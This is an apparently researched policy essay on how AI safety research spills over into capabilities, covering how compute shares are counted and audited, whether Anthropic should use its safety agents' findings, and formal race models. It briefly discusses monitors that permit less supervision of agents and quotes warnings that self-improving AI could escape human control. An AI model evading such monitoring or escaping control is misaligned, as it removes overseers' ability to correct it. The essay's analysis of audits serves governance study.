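Counting by label hides the drift completely, while the strict rule shows that safety-only work has halved. Companies that use different rules are also hard to compare. A company that reports 10% by label in the later year does half as much safety-only research as a company of the same size that reports 4% under the strict rule. Anthropic's 6% excludes mixed work, so it is closest to the strict figure, and the company's share by label could be considerably higher.

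Some proposals for slowing AI development use a strict rule too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly prefer to count too much work as capabilities research rather than too little. They want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects to avoid it.

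The strict rule would hinder some safety research. Dean and Larsen's main examples of capabilities research include experiments to improve algorithms and data, and generating or filtering data. The April agents' methods for correcting labels and discarding bad examples would probably count. If a company had to limit its capabilities research, its safety team would compete with the capabilities teams for permission to run such experiments. Westover and Sheffield exempt "narrow safety activities" from the limit, but say their definition would be easier to apply without this exemption.

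A company could publish the hours for all three kinds of work instead of choosing a single rule. Readers could then apply whichever rule they preferred and see any shift from safety-only to mixed work from one report to the next.

### Auditing the budget

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of the number of compute hours, but it is much harder to verify what they were used for.

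A company should at least publish its counting rule. Anthropic has partly done this by stating what it left out of the 6%, though data from a single week can't show drift. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that gives the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They want companies to start by including this report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, so that misreporting has consequences.

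An auditor could also classify each project twice, by its objective before the run and by its use afterwards. The first label should be locked before the run, as Chen and colleagues locked the mini-papers before training. The auditor might assign the second label six months after the run, after checking who used the result. A project that began as safety research and ended up in a programming product would count as drift, even if its researchers had been sincere.

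Dean and Larsen's proposed log would supply much of the evidence. It records the owner, processors, code and datasets behind each research job, and links the job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it launched. A separate field records whether output from models in use feeds into training, and a company would have to extend that field to cover the results of experiments.

To check the classification, Dean and Larsen would have the company describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 20% of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it. If the figure were 5%, the sample would have a 21% chance of missing it. The auditor also has to recognise a capabilities project from its description, and Dean and Larsen list misclassification among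 the loopholes they worry about most.

They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when a company is trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it is more than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example company report. An audit good enough to show that a company had greatly reduced its capabilities research might therefore be too imprecise to show whether some of its safety budget had shifted to capabilities research.

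Anthropic says outside evaluators will monitor its figures, which could include how it divides its compute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a random sample of its safety projects or a comparison of each project's purpose with how the company later used it.

All these checks measure drift by the amount of compute involved, so they are poor at detecting spillover from experiments that use little of it. Westover and Sheffield treat such experiments as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on total capabilities research. But the April agents' whole search used so little compute that a compute-weighted sample would probably never select it. If that search had produced a method that cut the compute needed for every later training run by 30%, the effect on capabilities would have been far out of proportion to the hours logged.

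Tracking which results enter production training would catch such cases. For each released model, the company would list the methods and datasets that came from its safety budget and record whether it used them to make the model safer, more capable or both. The staff who run training already need to know what goes into a model, so the list should be fairly easy to compile. Because the list would also be very useful to competitors, an evaluator could inspect it in full and publish only the totals, for example that a model used 12 results from safety projects, seven of them to improve general performance.

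## Whether a safety-focused lab should use its own spillover to stay at the frontier

Listing the safety results used in each new model would show how often a company uses its own spillover. Deciding whether it should is harder, especially for a company like Anthropic, which builds frontier models partly to make AI safer. If its safety agents find a method that makes training 30% more efficient, using it would help the company keep up with its rivals but would also bring more powerful models sooner.

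### The case for using it

The case for using spillover to stay at the frontier starts from the claim that safety researchers need the strongest models. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that some serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how failures change with scale, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need a large model to show it.

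The company admits this creates a "difficult trade-off". It doesn't want safety research to speed up dangerous technology, but it fears that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". Sam Bowman of Anthropic makes a similar argument in *The Checklist*, where he includes "a bunch of smaller improvements to our methods" among the things the company must not miss. Most spillover from safety agents would probably be small improvements like these.

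A leading company may also influence its rivals. When a safety practice draws new recruits to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this pressure works best coming from the leader, though he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

A lead can give a company time for safety work. A developer three months ahead of its rivals can use two of those months for extra testing and still be first. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

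A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes the choice as a bet. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet.

The bet looks worse if Anthropic's presence speeds up the race. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of finishing first, and the chance of a good result is 80% if it does and 60% if another lab does. The overall chance of a good result is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%, compared with 60% if Anthropic drops out. If the faster race lowers both chances by more than six points, the company would do more good by leaving. Using spillover can increase Anthropic's chance of finishing first, but it can also make the race faster.

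The argument that safety researchers need access to frontier models has weakened since 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a company could fall somewhat behind the frontier without its safety researchers running out of things to study.

### Laws, verification and other slow work

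The LessWrong post against making models better at philosophy also argues more generally that some safety work depends more on having enough time than on the quality of the tools. Campaigners need time to win support for a pause, and engineers need time to develop ways of verifying how other developers use their computing power. Anything that brings powerful AI closer leaves less time for both.

One commenter replied that better models also do more safety research in whatever time is left. The post's author agreed in part, but doubted that models from six months in the future would make it much easier to get bills through Congress. AI companies, by contrast, would find such models very useful.

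A forum note on differential technological development (advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones) makes the same argument with a toy calculation. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years means none of the four projects will finish in time, and completing all the other research wouldn't make up for that.

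The note's author therefore rejects the argument that a project is worthwhile because it produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability. The extra alignment progress is usually work that many people could do in parallel, and the project uses up time that the slow work needs.

Agents may weaken this argument as it applies to research, because a project that takes a person 25 years might take an agent much less time. They do less to speed up legislation. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Illinois's annual audits, for example, don't start until 2028. If spillover brings a dangerous model forward by a month, auditors have a month less to prepare for it.

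Rivals may also respond to a gain by speeding up. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the essay discussed neither the strong incentives to accelerate nor the effect on other labs. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages others both to adopt its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor exchange because those practices are inadequate, especially since a company can also set an example from second place.

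ChatGPT is the precedent people usually cite. In one forum exchange, a participant argued that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, after which Google competed harder and billions of dollars flowed into AI. The reply was that OpenAI had created the excitement by releasing ChatGPT free to everyone, and that critics should object to companies that generate hype rather than to safety research that improves products.

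If that is right, a company that uses a finding quietly will provoke its rivals less. But frontier models are expensive, and a company usually has to impress customers and investors to pay for them.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

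*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

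The signatories don't all accept the argument about time. Nate Soares signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement to develop AI as quickly as possible. They agree mainly that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to gain power.

The charge about pausing matters most for spillover because the case for building a lead depends on the company slowing down later. A company that has withdrawn a promise to slow down is harder to believe.

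Anthropic had answered a similar criticism in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development. This response does little to answer CAIS, which accuses the company of weakening that policy.

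Amodei also defended the company's strategy in the 30 November essay that proposed a waiting period for new models. He wrote that a race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### When a lead makes a race safer

Formal models of races help separate these arguments. The usual starting point is *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In a version with two labs, each lab has a capability level and chooses an amount of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, so a lab's score is its capability minus *s*. The lab with the higher score always wins, and the winner's *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

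Each lab values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures how much the lab dislikes losing.

Suppose both labs know that one is ahead by Δ. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The most safety the leader can afford without tempting the rival to overtake is therefore

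$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1.

In an invented case, *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it uses spillover to extend its lead to 0.3, it can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the rival also gets the finding, the lead returns to 0.2 and the chance of disaster to 60%. If only the rival uses it, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

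In this model, using a finding makes the race safer if the lab is a clear leader and can keep the finding to itself, but more dangerous if the lab is in second place and uses it to catch up. The model doesn't include time, so it can't measure the harm of leaving legislators and safety researchers fewer months to work.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager question two of its assumptions. In their model, the more capable lab doesn't always win, because research involves luck. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how strongly extra capability improves a lab's chances of winning. When the parameter is zero, both labs are equally likely to win whatever they do. The losing lab's actions can also contribute to a disaster in their model.

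When decisiveness is low, cutting safety isn't worth the risk, so the race is perfectly safe. As decisiveness rises, the danger almost always rises too. At first, the race is most dangerous when each lab knows only its own capability. It becomes most dangerous when capabilities are public only if the race is highly decisive. If the loser can also cause a disaster, the overall risk goes up because each lab benefits less from its own caution.

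Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. Still, decisiveness is a useful test of the case for using spillover. If a month's extra progress barely affects who wins, rivals have less reason to cut safety in response, but the company also has less reason to want that progress.

### When labs spend a safety gain on speed

Even a safety method that doesn't directly improve capabilities can speed up an AI race. Trager, Bova and colleagues examined this kind of trade-off in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*.

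Two equally capable labs each choose to be careful or fast. The chance of disaster is 4% if a careful lab wins and 20% if a fast lab wins. Each lab cares only about winning without a disaster. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to win; otherwise, the fast lab has an advantage. A new safety method, available to both labs, then halves the risks to 2% and 10%.

| Chance that a fast lab beats a careful one | Before the safety method | After the safety method |
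|---|---|---|
| 52% | Both careful, 4% risk | Both careful, 2% risk |
| 57% | Both careful, 4% risk | Both fast, 10% risk |
| 70% | Both fast, 20% risk | Both fast, 10% risk |

In the middle row, without the new method, a careful lab facing a careful rival has a 0.5 × 0.96 = 48% chance of winning safely. Going fast would give it 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%, so it stays careful. With the new method, being careful gives it 49% and going fast gives it 51.3%, so both labs speed up. Neither gains an advantage, and the risk of disaster more than doubles.

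The method reduces risk in the other two rows because it doesn't change what the labs do. In the first row, speed is worth too little to change their choices, and in the last row, both labs were already going fast.

A company could use a safety result to go faster even if the result doesn't make any model more capable. For example, a better monitor makes it safer to run agents with less supervision, and the company could respond by running ten times as many.

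### Using a finding later, or only for safety

A company could also use some of its spillover only in safety work, for example to train a better monitor, and not to advance the frontier. Anthropic did something like this with the first Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began deploying Claude only once publicly available models had narrowed the gap with it.

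A promise to use a finding only for safety would be harder to keep today because the same models do both safety and capabilities research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic reserved for internal use in 2026. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Keeping such a model from customers doesn't stop it from speeding up the company's own work. To make the promise credible, a company would have to let evaluators see which training runs used the finding and which teams used the resulting models.

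A company could instead hold findings in reserve, to use if a reckless rival pulled ahead. This would let it move more slowly now without giving up the chance to catch up. But the company would decide for itself what counts as an emergency, and a competitor's strong product launch might look like one. The reserve would also lose value as others made the same discoveries.

Releasing the reserve all at once could be dangerous too. Five findings that each make training 1.3 times as efficient would together make it about 3.7 times as efficient, if their effects multiply. Safety teams would face a sudden jump instead of five small steps.

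A fixed delay is the easiest promise to check, but its effect depends on when training begins. A 60-day hold that starts on 15 October would keep a finding out of a training run that begins in November but not out of one that begins in January. A company could therefore keep its promise without losing anything. The promise would be more meaningful if the delay were measured in models instead of days, so that a finding couldn't go into the company's next model.

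The last option is to use a finding only if rivals already have it. This would speed up overall AI progress the least, but it is the hardest promise to verify because companies keep their best methods secret. Researchers who want to use a method can easily persuade themselves that a competitor must have found it.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle tell one whether the other has a method, but even a yes or no would reveal a trade secret. A stricter rule would let a company use a method only after an outsider had published it. If several companies followed this rule, they would all hold back, but one that secretly broke it would gain an advantage.

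Anthropic could also change any of these policies by itself, as it did with its pause commitments. A promise would be more credible if the company needed an outside body's consent to withdraw it, or at least had to give notice long before the change took effect.

### The delayed training run

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay doesn't affect customers' access to current models.

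Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities, with a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

These judgements are compatible. Amodei is considering when Anthropic's next model will arrive, while the forecasters are estimating when AI will become dangerous. Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research, so the January run can use whatever the company learns in the meantime, including any spillover from its safety agents. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) similarly argues that researchers carry on during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed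 one.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One suspected that the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for post-training anyway. Another replied that moving many researchers to safety was a big sacrifice, and pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have kept its place in the race despite the delay.

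The estimate is for a training delay, so it doesn't apply directly to a withheld finding. But similar limits apply, because the company's other research continues and rivals may make the discovery themselves. Even a 1.3-fold gain that nobody else ever found would be worth only about a month in the earlier example. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. One lab would have to withhold many important findings to gain that much time, and would probably lose its lead long before then.

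A company could take this as permission to use all of its spillover, since its own contribution to the pace of development is small. If every company reasoned that way, together they would use up far more time than any of them could save alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

Using most of what agents have found so far would probably do as little harm as publishing it. Using a large, new capability gain could do more harm, so a company could offer to keep such gains out of its frontier models if its main rivals do the same, with evaluators checking all the companies. In the meantime, it could use the findings to make its existing models safer.
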